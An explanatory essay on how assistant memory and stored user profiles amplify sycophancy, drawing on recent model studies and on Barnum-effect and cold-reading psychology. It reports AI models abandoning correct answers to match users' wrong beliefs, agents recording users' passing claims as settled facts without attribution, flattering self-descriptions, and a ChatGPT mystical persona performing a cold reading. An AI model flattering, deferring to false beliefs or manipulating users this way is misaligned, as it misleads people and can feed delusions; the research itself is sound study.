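On science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned only 1.5% of its right answers for the user's wrong one when it had the original chat, and at most 4.3% when it had notes. On moral questions, which came from a dataset limited to cases where most people agree on the right thing to do, the rate was 6.1% with the chat and 41.0% with notes from a system called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates on these questions were 1.6% and 40.2%. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes per moral question, about 47 tokens in all.

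In those runs the simulated assistant had kindly corrected the user. The researchers also varied how the two behaved, with these results for GPT-5.2 on the moral questions (percentage of right answers abandoned):

| Earlier chat | Whole chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed with the user | 15.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 24.8 |
| Assistant objected, user held firm | 5.3 | 42.1 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
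| Assistant objected, user gave way | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

When the model had the whole chat, an objection from the assistant cut the rate by two-thirds. With Mem0, the objection made almost no difference, apparently because Mem0 takes its notes from what the user says. After a chat in which the assistant objected four times, Mem0 can keep just one line recording what the user believes. When the user conceded, the correction was in the user's own words, and Mem0 kept it.

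This may be relevant to ChatGPT, because its 2025 profile left out the assistant's side of recent chats, which would have excluded objections as well as compliments. But Bensal and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT's memory, and its background summaries may well have recorded some of the corrections.

This may not all be flattery, either. When the planted belief was correct, Mem0's notes turned 87% of GPT-5.2's wrong moral answers into right ones, though only about ten of its 200 answers were wrong to begin with. A model that follows a note whether it is right or wrong seems more gullible than flattering. The extracted notes also swayed more moral answers when the prompt presented them as memories (31.2%) than when it presented them as past chat (20.0%).

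### Assistants that decide what to write down

In the studies so far, the model had no control over what went into the notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models inside two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which let a model keep its own files about the user. In one of the paper's 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and that people should catalog everything using a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for clients, without mentioning the method, the agent tells the clients to catalog every item.

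At least one of three follow-up answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Counting a run when any one of its answers relied on the claim makes both rates higher. The agents chose which claims to save, so part of the gap could come from claims that were easy to go along with anyway. Comparing runs of the same task deals with that problem and still leaves a gap of 28.4 percentage points. However, a model already inclined to agree in a given run could have both saved the claim and relied on it later for that reason.

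In 38.8% of runs, the agent's notes recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact. In 25.0% of runs, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. If a later answer repeats such a note, the user could easily mistake their own remark for the assistant's independent judgment.

Newer models did better. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. Across four developers, the rate when the agent had saved the claim fell from 75.9% with their previous models to 40.8% with their latest. When the agent hadn't saved the claim, the rate fell from 47.3% to 16.8%. The gap between the two rates narrowed only a little, from about 29 points to 24.

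### The right profile and somebody else's

Jain and colleagues' unrelated conversations raise the possibility that the stored text hardly needs to concern the user. Barnum experiments similarly test whether a text has to be about the person reading it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues in effect tested this with 14 models.

The study used 3,298 messages from 953 invented people, with each message designed to invite undeserved agreement. A model answered each message with no profile, with the sender's one-paragraph profile, or with the profile of someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race. The score counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning failure to challenge a claim that needed challenging, so models were not penalized for agreeing with a user who was right.

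The right profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to about 29%. The wrong profile raised it by 0.35 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a profile had to be about the user to have a detectable effect. With conversations, a long stretch of the user's own past chats raised agreement by 1.7 points and a stretch of a stranger's chats raised it by 2.2, while math and science exchanges of the same length lowered it by 1.5. Personal talk of any kind seems to have had a small effect, whoever it came from.

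In the profile result, the models may have been responding to whether the profile matched the message's topic, not whether it belonged to the sender. The researchers built each message around the person it supposedly came from, so the right profile was usually also the relevant one. If a man's profile says that he breeds pigeons and his message makes a wild claim about pigeons, his profile lends the claim some support, and a stranger's profile about accountancy doesn't. Adding the profile of a different pigeon breeder would help to separate the two explanations.

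Some of the messages were about the AI itself, including its supposed feelings, its consciousness or a special bond with the user. For these, the right profile raised inappropriate agreement from 18.9% to 30.5%, a larger increase than the average. For users' beliefs about themselves, including grandiose and paranoid ones, the rate rose from 29.8% to 35.8%. Both subjects come up in accounts of AI-associated delusions, so the increases are worrying even though the people were invented. The researchers think the effects are probably smaller in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of what a user wants.

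### Which models show the effect

All 14 models in the Meta study became more agreeable when given the right profile, but the increase ranged from 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini to 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a profile had no significant effect on GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

Llama 4 Scout may have been bad at writing profiles, as Jain and colleagues suggest. A related model, Llama 4 Maverick, did become more agreeable when the Meta team gave it prewritten profiles. For some Claude models, inappropriate agreement was already so rare that a profile had little to amplify. But on a finer seven-step scale, agreeableness increased in all 14 models, including these.

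A model's developer is a poor guide to how much memory will increase its flattery. Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-largest increase in Jain and colleagues' study, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 40.2% of its right answers on MIST's moral questions when it had Mem0's notes. The content of the stored text probably matters more. A model can easily disagree with a user when it has only a general description of them, whereas MIST's notes recorded the user's opinion on the very question that came next. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the 18 models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, but it still changed 41.0% of its right answers when it had Mem0's notes.

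The surrounding software also makes a large difference. In Mao and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs inside Hermes-Agent and 20.7% inside OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed much more often inside OpenClaw. The position of the profile matters too. In the Meta study, its effect fell from 7.0 points to 3.9 when 32,000 tokens of math and science separated the profile from the question. The Meta team ran every model with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, so it is unknown whether that mode would weaken or strengthen the effect.

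## Why general statements feel personal

An answer supports the claim only if the user takes it as insight, however specific or flattering it is. Psychologists have studied this reaction since the 1940s, mostly with texts that contained no information about their readers. If people feel known by a text that would suit almost anyone, a user who feels known by ChatGPT may be reacting to something other than its memory.

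### Forer's classroom

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes meeting a night-club graphologist who read customers' characters from their handwriting. The graphologist offered his clients' agreement as proof that his method worked. Forer suggested that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded.

He tried something like this on his introductory psychology class. He told the students about his own questionnaire, which asked about the hobbies, reading and secret hopes of their ideal person, and they wanted to take it. A week after 39 of them filled it in, he gave each one a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. To keep the students from comparing sketches, he encouraged their wish for secrecy and used a quiz due that day as an excuse to seat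 them two places apart.

One statement was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." According to others, the students had a lot of unused ability, seemed disciplined but felt insecure inside, and were sociable at some times and reserved at others. The students first rated the questionnaire and the sketch as a whole from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain.

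Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, eighteen gave it a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. They rated the questionnaire slightly higher, at 4.31 on average. Forer then asked who thought the test had done a good job, and nearly every student raised a hand. He read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. All the hands went up again, and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies to try on their friends.

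On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements, and there is no reason to think they were wrong, since most people are critical of themselves and sometimes doubt their decisions. But only two students accepted all 13, so at least fourteen of those who called the sketch perfect had rejected or doubted some part of it.

The students also gave the questionnaire undeserved credit. Those who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but Forer found no such relationship for the questionnaire. The student most critical of the sketch accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that once enough of a description fits, people accept all of it and then extend that approval to the test that supposedly produced it. Almost every questionnaire rating was a 4 or 5, and with so little variation, the missing relationship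 is weak evidence for his conclusion. The pattern still matters for AI assistants, because a user who moves from "that's true" to "it understands me" is making the same kind of inference.

The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't know whether the students would have rated a different text lower. They were also rating their own teacher's test, on sheets with their names on them, and some may have been polite. Three weeks later Forer told the class that he had erased the names, and asked the 32 students present to write down the ratings they remembered giving. The erasure was apparently a pretext, since he then compared each student's remembered ratings with the originals. Eight of the sixteen who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower mark, and nobody remembered a higher one. He took this as a defense of wounded self-esteem. If he was right, people who have stopped believing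 in a chatbot's insight may also remember being less impressed than they were.

In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin report a much larger demonstration at the University of Nantes, for which politeness to a teacher is a less likely explanation. Over five years, 2,269 psychology students took a fake personality test online before their first course on psychological measurement. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, it had 30 ordinary items, such as "I tend to procrastinate", followed by 20 "life dreams", including winning the lottery and living forever. About 85% of the students rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% said they would use it as working psychologists. The average rating was 3.59 on a scale from 0 to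 5, compared with 4.31 for Forer's questionnaire, so the effect was weaker than in Forer's class but still clear.

### How much a statement says about one person

A statement can be true of a person and still say very little about that person in particular. One way to measure how specific it is uses the share of people, *p*, of whom it is true. The statement then carries

log₂(1/p) bits

of information. One bit is enough to cut a group of candidates in half. A statement true of 90% of people carries 0.15 bits and hardly narrows the group at all, while one true of 5% carries 4.3 bits.

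The shares in the first three rows below come from Forer's published counts of how many students accepted each statement. The shares in the last two rows are assumptions chosen only for illustration.

| Statement | Share of people | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." | 38 of 39 | 0.04 |
| "Your sexual adjustment has presented problems for you." | 18 of 39 | 1.1 |
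| "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic." | 12 of 39 | 1.7 |
| You are a vegetarian. | 1 in 20 (assumed) | 4.3 |
| You are a vegetarian with two children, and you live in Leeds. | 1 in 8,000 (assumed) | 13.0 |

Two of the 39 students accepted the entire sketch, so its 13 statements together carry log₂(39/2), or about 4.3 bits. By this rough estimate, which depends on only two people, Forer's sketch was about as specific as the single word "vegetarian". When statements are independent, their bits add up, so an assistant needs only a few ordinary stored facts to describe someone far more narrowly than Forer did.

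The formula uses the real share of people a statement fits, but readers can only guess that share. Suppose a student thinks that only a third of people are self-critical. To her, the statement that she is self-critical seems to carry log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, when in Forer's class it carried 0.04. Nearly all of the apparent insight comes from her mistake about other people, which she can make even if she knows herself well.

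A user who reads that she is a vegetarian with two children in Leeds doesn't need to make this mistake to feel that the statement is about her. Its 13 bits measure how narrowly it picks her out, regardless of whether she typed in those facts herself or how pleasant the statement is to read.

### Believing that the text is about oneself

In 1972 the psychologists Snyder and Larson gave people the same general personality sketch, telling some that it came from their own test results and others that it was generally true of people. People found the sketch more accurate when they thought it was about them, according to *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of the research since Forer. Several later teams got the same result, while two found no significant difference. *Cold Reading* (Hyman, 1977) gives the typical ratings in experiments by Snyder's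 group as between 3 and 4 out of 5 when the sketch was presented as general and around 4.5 when it was presented as personal.

Another of that group's experiments comes closer to what happens with an assistant. The researchers passed off a general sketch as a horoscope. People who heard that it was true of everyone gave it an average of 3.24. Those who had supplied the year and month of their birth gave it 3.76, and those who had also supplied the day gave it 4.38, according to Kaye, in *Valuing the Irrational*, and the science news site SciTechDaily. (Hyman prints 4.98 for the last group, which is probably a slip, since almost everyone would have had to give the top mark.)

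The birth dates had no effect on the text. People seem to have found the sketch more accurate because they had given more information about themselves. Similarly, a user who knows that an assistant has stored two years of her chats might find a stock answer personal even if the software used none of them. An experiment that varied only what the model received would miss this effect. If the experiment also told users which version they had, it could not separate this effect from that of the stored facts.

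The label on a text can change how people judge it as a whole, even when they agree with each statement in it. In the 1950s, Hyman and his students at Harvard gave two groups a version of Forer's sketch, telling one group it was an astrological reading and the other it was the result of a new personality test. The two groups accepted the individual statements equally. But students who thought the sketch came from a test rated it higher overall, and in conversation they described it as a unique account of themselves. The others said it fitted them because it would fit anybody. Students at the time had a low opinion of astrology, which seems to have been enough to make them notice how general the statements were.

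People can also notice that a sketch is general when someone asks them. In experiments from 1977 onward, Greene asked students separately whether a general sketch was accurate and whether it described them as unique individuals. They said yes to the first question and no to the second, and saw that the sketch would suit their classmates just as well. In a later study, students judged a general sketch to be more accurate than their real test results but less individual. Dickson and Kelly suspect that people rarely ask themselves whether a sketch is unique to them, because they so often treat an accurate sketch as proof that the test works. If researchers studying AI assistants ask users only "How accurate was this?", they can't tell those who feel uniquely known from those who are agreeing with the obvious.

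### General texts against specific ones

A British experiment reported in *Belief in Astrology* (French, Fowler and colleagues, 1991) made the comparison missing from Forer's study. The researchers told 52 people, mostly sixth-form college students, that the experiment compared three computer programs for casting horoscopes. Each person rated a horoscope based on their own birth date, one based on somebody else's, and Forer's sketch without the line about sex.

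On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave Forer's sketch an average of 3.69, their own horoscopes 3.08 and other people's 3.06. They also found the sketch more personally applicable than either horoscope, although it was the only text they all received. Twenty of the 52 readers thought the sketch was evidence for astrology, compared with 11 for their own horoscope. The 14 disbelievers also rated the sketch highest, at 3.29.

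Real horoscopes mix general statements with more specific ones. Astrologers describe a typical Aries, for instance, as energetic, selfish and aggressive, which a timid Aries will reject. A writer who knows nothing about the reader does better with general statements, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong. A stored profile removes or at least weakens this trade-off by letting an assistant be both specific and right, provided its notes are accurate.

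Accurate information doesn't always beat a general sketch, though. In 1955 Sundberg had two experienced psychologists write descriptions of 44 students from their answers to a long, carefully standardized personality test. Each student then chose between the real description and a fake one that would suit most people, and 26 picked the fake. These students couldn't reliably recognize their own descriptions. Hyman concludes that general statements are more persuasive than the best tailored ones, but the numbers are too small to support that. Random choices would give 22 fakes on average, and 26 or more would not be unusual.

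Some students have done better at recognizing their own results. When Greene and colleagues gave students their true personality scores alongside the reverse of those scores, senior and graduate students could tell which were theirs. Second-year students could not in the first experiment but could in a second, and they were better at recognizing their scores for intellectual abilities than for personality. Dickson and Kelly argue that people accept Barnum statements because the statements fit and readers have nothing to compare them with, not simply because they are gullible. They point out that hardly anyone would accept the statement "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey."

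This suggests that the effect of a stored fact depends on what it is about. A user can immediately check whether an assistant has her sister's name right, but it is much harder to check a remark that she puts other people's needs before her own, even if a model inferred it from hundreds of her messages. About half of the saved ChatGPT memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* contained psychological insights, which are hard to check in the same way.

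### Praise, criticism and the assessor

People accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. Dickson and Kelly found only one exception, a 1973 study in which judges scored students' written comments. When two later teams asked students for direct ratings, the students showed the usual preference for praise. Part of this preference may reflect accuracy rather than vanity. "You are considerate" is probably true of more people than "You are cruel", so a researcher who makes a description more flattering usually makes it more accurate too.

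Descriptions may be more convincing when they mix praise with small faults. Hyman's group collected statements that at least 80% of Harvard students accepted as true of themselves, then had other students judge how desirable and how common each trait was. The most acceptable sketches were about three-quarters desirable traits that sounded rare and one-quarter undesirable traits that sounded common. The small faults seemed to make the compliments plausible. An assistant that mentions a forgivable weakness could therefore seem more insightful than one that only praises, even though raters counting compliments would score it as less sycophantic.

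In a 1965 study by Mosher, people with a stronger need for approval were more willing to accept favorable personality sketches and less willing to accept unfavorable ones. The correlations were modest, at around 0.3. If this carries over to assistants, the same flattering answer will impress some users more than others, and an average over all users will hide this difference.

The authority of the person giving the description matters less than one might expect. In 1963 Ulrich and colleagues had students test their friends and give them a fake result. The friends rated it 4.05 on average, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment where a psychologist had delivered it. Snyder and Larson found no difference between a graduate student and a clinical psychologist, with ratings averaging 4.6 for both. In a third study, by Orpen and Jamotte, a sketch scored 3.48 when people thought a psychologist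 had analyzed their answers and 2.37 when they thought a fellow student had. Dickson and Kelly report that this difference was not statistically significant either, which is surprising for a gap of more than a point. They do accept that people take criticism more readily from someone of high status.

Hyman disagrees and lists the reader's apparent competence among the things that make a sketch acceptable. The two positions are partly compatible, because his Harvard experiment varied the method (astrology or a psychological test), while the studies in the review mostly varied who carried it out. People may care whether the method is respectable without caring much who uses it.

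Attributing a sketch to a computer also made little difference. In Orpen and Jamotte's study, a sketch attributed to a computer got exactly the same average score as one attributed to a psychologist, and two other teams found no reliable advantage for printouts over handwriting. In one of these studies, the researchers had expected a computer's prestige to make criticism easier to accept, but it didn't. These experiments date from the 1970s and early 1980s, when the computer could only print a result. A program that answers questions in fluent prose might have more influence, but the early work gives no reason to assume that people give a statement more weight simply because it comes from a machine.

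A description can also change its reader, or at least how the reader answers questions. In 1974 Delaney and Woodyard gave people astrological profiles that called them either high or low in dominance and in their liking for change. Those told they were high in these traits later rated themselves higher on a personality questionnaire. A reader's agreement is therefore poor evidence that a description was right, since the description may have helped produce it.

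### Predictions with an AI's name on them

The first experiments to apply this work to AI still used fixed texts. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition*, had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and then play a simulated investment game. Each person received three predictions about their future investing, which the researchers had invented but which supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants, chosen at random, got positive predictions, and the rest got negative ones.

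People found the AI predictions rather convincing. A woman with a bachelor's degree who received a positive AI prediction would give its validity an estimated rating of 5.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while ratings for personality psychology were indistinguishable from those for AI. The gap between positive and negative predictions was larger than the gap between AI and astrology. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower than positive ones, which puts a negative AI prediction at about 3.9, close to the middle of the scale.

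*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis (Lee, 2024), reports a second analysis of data from the same 238 people. They judged the positive predictions to be more personalized as well as more valid, although none of them had been personalized. People seem to infer partly from pleasant content that a text is about them. This would make it hard for users to tell sycophancy from personalization, and an assistant might seem to know someone better simply because it had become more complimentary.

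People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, even after Lee and colleagues controlled for many other traits. The researchers call this "rational superstition". Belief in the paranormal also predicted higher ratings of the AI's validity. Ratings rose by 0.02 points for each point on the paranormal belief scale, where participants scored between 15 and 95, so the strongest and weakest believers would differ by about 1.6 points. People with a more analytic thinking style were not significantly less likely to believe the predictions. But each participant rated all three sources, and some people give high ratings to whatever a researcher shows them, which could explain some of the link between belief in AI and belief in astrology.

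The experiment also had no accurate predictions for comparison, and the participants couldn't reply to the texts. It showed that an AI label doesn't make people immune to the Barnum effect, but it didn't measure how much they would gain from an assistant that knew something about them.

### Fortunes and oracles

Some people now openly use assistants as fortune-tellers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, analyzed 1,045 social media posts from RedNote and Weibo and interviewed 20 users. Users typically told the model to act as a master of a traditional fortune-telling method and gave it their birth details. The most common method was Bazi, which reads a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth. Romance came up in 27% of posts and careers in 23%.

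This closely resembles Snyder's birth-date experiment, except that the user gets an answer composed on the spot. The hour of someone's birth gives a model no useful information about a job application. Still, 61% of the posts were positive, often praising the accuracy of the predictions, and only 6% were negative. Enthusiasts are probably over-represented, because the researchers collected the top search results from RedNote, and people who find a fortune dull have little reason to post it. Some posters recognized the risk and warned that AI tells people what they want to hear.

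The practice seems fairly harmless from the interviews. Users said they wanted emotional support more than accurate forecasts, and they filtered what they were told. The fortunes rarely changed their beliefs or decisions, though some users reported slight shifts in outlook and small changes in behavior. Lin and colleagues explain the reactions partly by the Barnum effect, but they did not vary the texts, so they couldn't separate it from ordinary wishful thinking. Their work does show that a person can enjoy a startlingly apt reading, tell thousands of strangers about it, and carry on much as before. For personalization to feed ideas of reference, some users would have to take such readings considerably more seriously.

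People also ask assistants personal questions that don't involve fortune-telling. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked for prompts that ask a model to make a personal judgment for the user, such as whether to leave a relationship. They distinguish these from prompts that ask for help thinking it through. A user who asks "Was I wrong?" after an argument wants the model to judge, while one who asks how the other person might see it can still judge for himself.

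One study analyzed 68,000 prompts from public collections and another 140,000 that 52 people donated from their own histories. Among the donors' personal questions, the share that asked for a verdict or decision grew over time. The donors underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the figures. In a separate study of 1,015 people, those who had talked with sycophantic or biased models made more of these requests. People who often ask an assistant what to do, without realizing how often, have given it a good deal of authority, even if they don't believe it has special insight.

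Cheng and colleagues also describe how assistants differ from older oracles. The result of a coin toss or tarot draw doesn't depend on who is asking, and people have to work out for themselves what an ambiguous answer means. They can discover what they wanted by noticing that they are disappointed with how the coin fell. A chatbot gives a specific and confident answer, which may lean toward what the user already prefers.

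In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, which Hyman retells, participants described a serious personal problem and then asked a counselor in the next room yes-or-no questions. The answers followed a table of random numbers, yet the typical participant was sure that the counselor had understood the problem and was giving sound advice. The answers contained no praise and used no stored information, so their apparent meaning came from the participants' own effort to interpret them. Hyman considers this effort a normal part of understanding anything, since people always have to fill in what a message leaves out. On that view, an assistant's more detailed answers may leave less for the user to fill in, and the Barnum effect would explain less of their appeal than it does for a horoscope.

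### Asking ChatGPT what it knows

In October 2024, when ChatGPT's memory was still a list of short notes, users began sharing a prompt that asked it to draw on all their past interactions and tell them one thing they might not know about themselves. Many found the answers impressive. Willison (2024) tried the prompt in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*. His notes recorded little more than that he was a Python programmer with a Mac, spoke and consulted in public, and had written some open-source software, including a tool for using language models from a terminal.

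ChatGPT told Willison that he consistently combined efficiency with creativity, that he might not fully recognize this about himself, and that he had a natural ability to "create tools that are both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". Willison saw this as the Barnum effect. He had read his stored notes before he ran the prompt, and when he compared them with the answer, "the illusion instantly fell apart", because the answer reflected only that he had mentioned some projects.

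The answer named his projects, so it was not purely a Barnum text, but it used a few accurate details to introduce praise that would suit almost any programmer. Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 1,000 has built a terminal tool for language models, while 80% of programmers would agree that they are practical and creative. Mentioning the tool then gives about 10 bits of information about the user, and the praise gives about 0.3. A reader who is struck by the whole paragraph could easily think the praise is as specific as the detail beside it.

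The prompt also makes the answer hard to check. A person can test "You have a sister in Leeds" against what he knows, but when he asks for something he may not know about himself, he loses his best way of spotting a mistake. An answer that doesn't sound like him could still be a real discovery.

Some users objected to Willison's post, and he granted that the result might be better grounded for people with fuller memories and more revealing chats. This matters more now because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all draw on past chats, so the same question could produce anything from a stock compliment to a fair summary of a hundred real conversations. Willison's single trial shows how little material is enough to produce a convincing answer, but more material could still make the answer better grounded.

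None of these experiments compares a general description with one that a current assistant wrote from the reader's own profile, so they don't show how much stored facts add. An experiment could give each user three descriptions of similar length and warmth: one like Forer's, one the assistant wrote from the user's profile, and one it wrote from a stranger's. The researchers would tell half the users that each text was personal and the other half that it was general. This would separate the effect of the stored facts from the effect of believing they had been used.

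Users would then rate each description's accuracy, estimate how many other people it would fit, and say how the assistant could have known what it wrote. If they rated Forer's text as highly as the one from their own profile, stored facts would add little to the Barnum effect. If they rated their own higher but correctly traced it to things they had typed, memory would have improved the description without making the assistant seem to have special insight. If the claim is right, the accurate details would instead lead people to credit the assistant with knowledge they never gave it.

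## Cold reading compared with an assistant that remembers

Forer's students read their sketches in silence, but a psychic's client nods, frowns and answers back, and a good psychic uses these reactions. *The cold reading technique* (Dutton, 1988) describes a process that starts from the Barnum effect. The psychic makes calculated guesses about the client's background and problems, watches the client's reactions, and elaborates until the reading seems too apt to have an ordinary explanation. People answer back to assistants too, so cold reading should be a closer comparison than a printed sketch.

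### How a reading goes

Hyman read palms for money in his teens and later taught students the technique so that they could see how well it worked. His procedure comes down to six steps:

1. *Set expectations.* The reader claims only modest talents and tells the client that success depends on her cooperation. If a message is unclear, she must work out what it means in her own life.
2. *Open with general statements.* Most clients come about love, money or health, so the reader touches on each.
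3. *Watch the reaction.* The client's eyes, posture and voice show whether a guess was close.
4. *Elaborate what lands.*
5. *Drop what misses*, or change what it meant.
6. *Return the client's own disclosures as insight*, after a suitable delay.

A cold reader can infer a lot from observation alone. Hyman retells a story from the 1930s about a young woman who wore a wedding band, expensive jewelry, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader guessed that her husband had recently died and left her poor, and that she now had a job that kept her standing. He then concluded, correctly, that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon, and he told her to go ahead.

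Most of the specific details in a reading come from the client, though. Readers "fish" for them by phrasing guesses as questions. Roe's encyclopedia entry *Cold Reading* reprints an invented example in which a psychic mentions a car crash and the client replies that it was her brother. The psychic says his shoulder hurts. She says the injuries were to his head, and the psychic agrees that his head and shoulder both hurt. The psychic then asks how he could possibly have known about her brother.

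This can work even though it sounds crude. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did 75% of the talking. Afterward she insisted that she hadn't said a word and praised the reader for telling her so much.

### The client does most of the work

Hyman calls the client's active participation the most crucial part of the method. Once the client accepts that she must make sense of the reading, she searches her memory for something specific that fits each statement, and later remembers that instead of the vague statement. Roe gives an example from Canadian television, where a psychic told the host that she saw the month of January and that it must have some strong connection with him. The host was skeptical of the reading overall, but still credited her with working out that his birthday was in January, even though she had never mentioned a birthday.

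The reader's theory hardly matters if the client contributes this much. After several years Hyman believed in palmistry himself, until a fellow performer suggested telling clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. He tried it with a few clients, and they received the readings as well as ever.

Some popular explanations of the client's role in cold reading have weaker support. Roe found little evidence for the common claim that clients remember accurate statements better than inaccurate ones. Another theory is that clients underestimate how many other people a statement would fit. Susan Blackmore tested this in a survey of newspaper readers, using oddly specific statements such as having a scar on the left knee or owning a recording of Handel's *Water Music*. Respondents thought these were more likely to be true of other people than of themselves, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

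### Bjarnason's argument

Bjarnason (2023), an Icelandic web developer, argued in the essay *The LLMentalist Effect* that the technology industry had accidentally automated the psychic's con. In his account, the people most likely to keep using a chatbot are enthusiasts, and publicity has already prepared them to see intelligence in it. They ask a question and get an answer that sounds specific to them but is, in his view, statistically generic. They find ways in which it fits, ask more questions, and become more convinced with every round. He also blames training, because the people who rate answers are often low-paid workers without the time or knowledge to check facts. They reward answers that sound right, so the model learns to produce the kind of statements psychics use.

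Hyman had made a similar comparison in 1977, when he called Joseph Weizenbaum's program Doctor a primitive cold reader. Doctor imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. When it was stuck, it could return to an earlier topic, such as the user's depression, and ask how the present one related to it. Many users became emotionally involved even though they knew Doctor was a simple program, and some refused to believe that no human was at the other end.

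Bjarnason was trying to explain why chatbots seem intelligent, but the argument works better as an explanation of why people feel that a chatbot knows them. Whether a program written by a chatbot runs doesn't depend on what the user wants to believe, but there may be no test of a remark about the user's character except the user's reaction. *A psychic's con* (2025), a blog post about the essay, also objects that the essay's title primes readers to be skeptical and that its opening statements seem designed to close off some lines of enquiry.

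A more serious problem with Bjarnason's argument is the word "generic". A cold reader's opening line is generic because it is true of nearly everyone. A language model's answer is instead a likely continuation of the particular text it was given. "Your basil needs a lamp, because your kitchen faces north" may be a very likely answer given one woman's stored profile and still be false for most people who grow basil. The argument depends on chatbots giving answers that would suit almost anybody. They do give such answers, but predicting text doesn't require them to.

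Cold reading can be automated deliberately. For a doctoral thesis, *Immediate and Accessible Grief Treatment via Cold Reading Chatbots*, Tracey built several chatbots that played a psychic medium for bereaved people. One followed a fixed script and could deliver a simple reading from start to finish, but it couldn't stray from the script. Another used a neural network trained on dialogue and picked up some general conversation, but struggled with the full technique. Tracey blamed a shortage of training data, a problem that large commercial models are much less likely to have.

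### The mystical personas

The closest example to a real cold reading by a commercial assistant is in Lopez's *How AI Manipulates*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Lopez had been collecting cases in which chatbots took on a mystical character, often fixated on spirals, and encouraged users to "awaken" more of them. In one transcript from July 2025, a man who had told ChatGPT almost nothing about himself pasted in a short mystical prompt that was circulating online and asked what it knew about him. ChatGPT responded with what Lopez calls a classic cold reading, which soon became a mythologized version of one of the man's childhood memories.

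A commenter on the post wrote that such personas seem to rely "almost exclusively on Barnum statements" to hook their users. This is only an impression, since nobody has counted the statements and Lopez had found only one transcript that captured the process from the beginning. If it is right, the personas may not need memory to hook users, because a Barnum statement requires no stored facts. Lopez later tried the same prompt on a newer version of ChatGPT with memory and customization switched off, and got a persona that felt much the same, though it presented itself more carefully as fiction. The man's own account may have contained saved memories, so we can't rule out that they contributed. In an earlier post, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez describes many of the cases as fairly benign and psychosis as the exception.

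### Where an assistant fits the procedure

An assistant's maker sets expectations through advertising and warnings. Bjarnason thinks the warnings help the illusion, since a user who has read that it is "early days" for the technology can excuse any mistake. This seems partly right, but makers who warn users to check important facts are asking them to look for errors, whereas a psychic asks clients to look for a fit. People may not act on the warnings, though. Gotlib, in *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That’s a Problem*, cites an experiment by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn in which half the audience was told that a "psychic" was a magician using tricks. Many of the people who were told this still believed his powers were real, especially if they already believed in the paranormal. Gotlib infers that reminding users that they are talking to a language model won't do much either. That may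 be right, but a magician performs in order to seem psychic, while most people use assistants for tasks such as finding recipes and making spreadsheets.

The cold reader's general opening mostly has no counterpart in conversations with an assistant. A cold reader has to speak first about a stranger, while an assistant waits for a question and can simply answer it. The assistant is in the reader's position only when it has little information about a user who asks it to describe him, as the man in Lopez's transcript did.

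A text assistant also can't see the user's face. It relies on typed replies, which makes it closer to what Roe calls warm reading, where the reader works from what the client says aloud. Typed replies are much more informative than facial expressions, because people tell assistants their problems in full paragraphs. An assistant can also fish for information if it's instructed to draw the user out, though most aren't.

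When a user approves of a guess, an assistant elaborates on it much as a psychic does, because the approval becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the guess is wrong, a psychic might reinterpret it. One who asks about a relative in uniform and gets a blank look might say that the uniform belongs to a postman bringing news. An assistant can do this too, but it often just apologizes, and the mistake stays on the screen. The transcript also records what the user said, so it would have shown the tea-leaf client, who denied speaking, that she had spoken.

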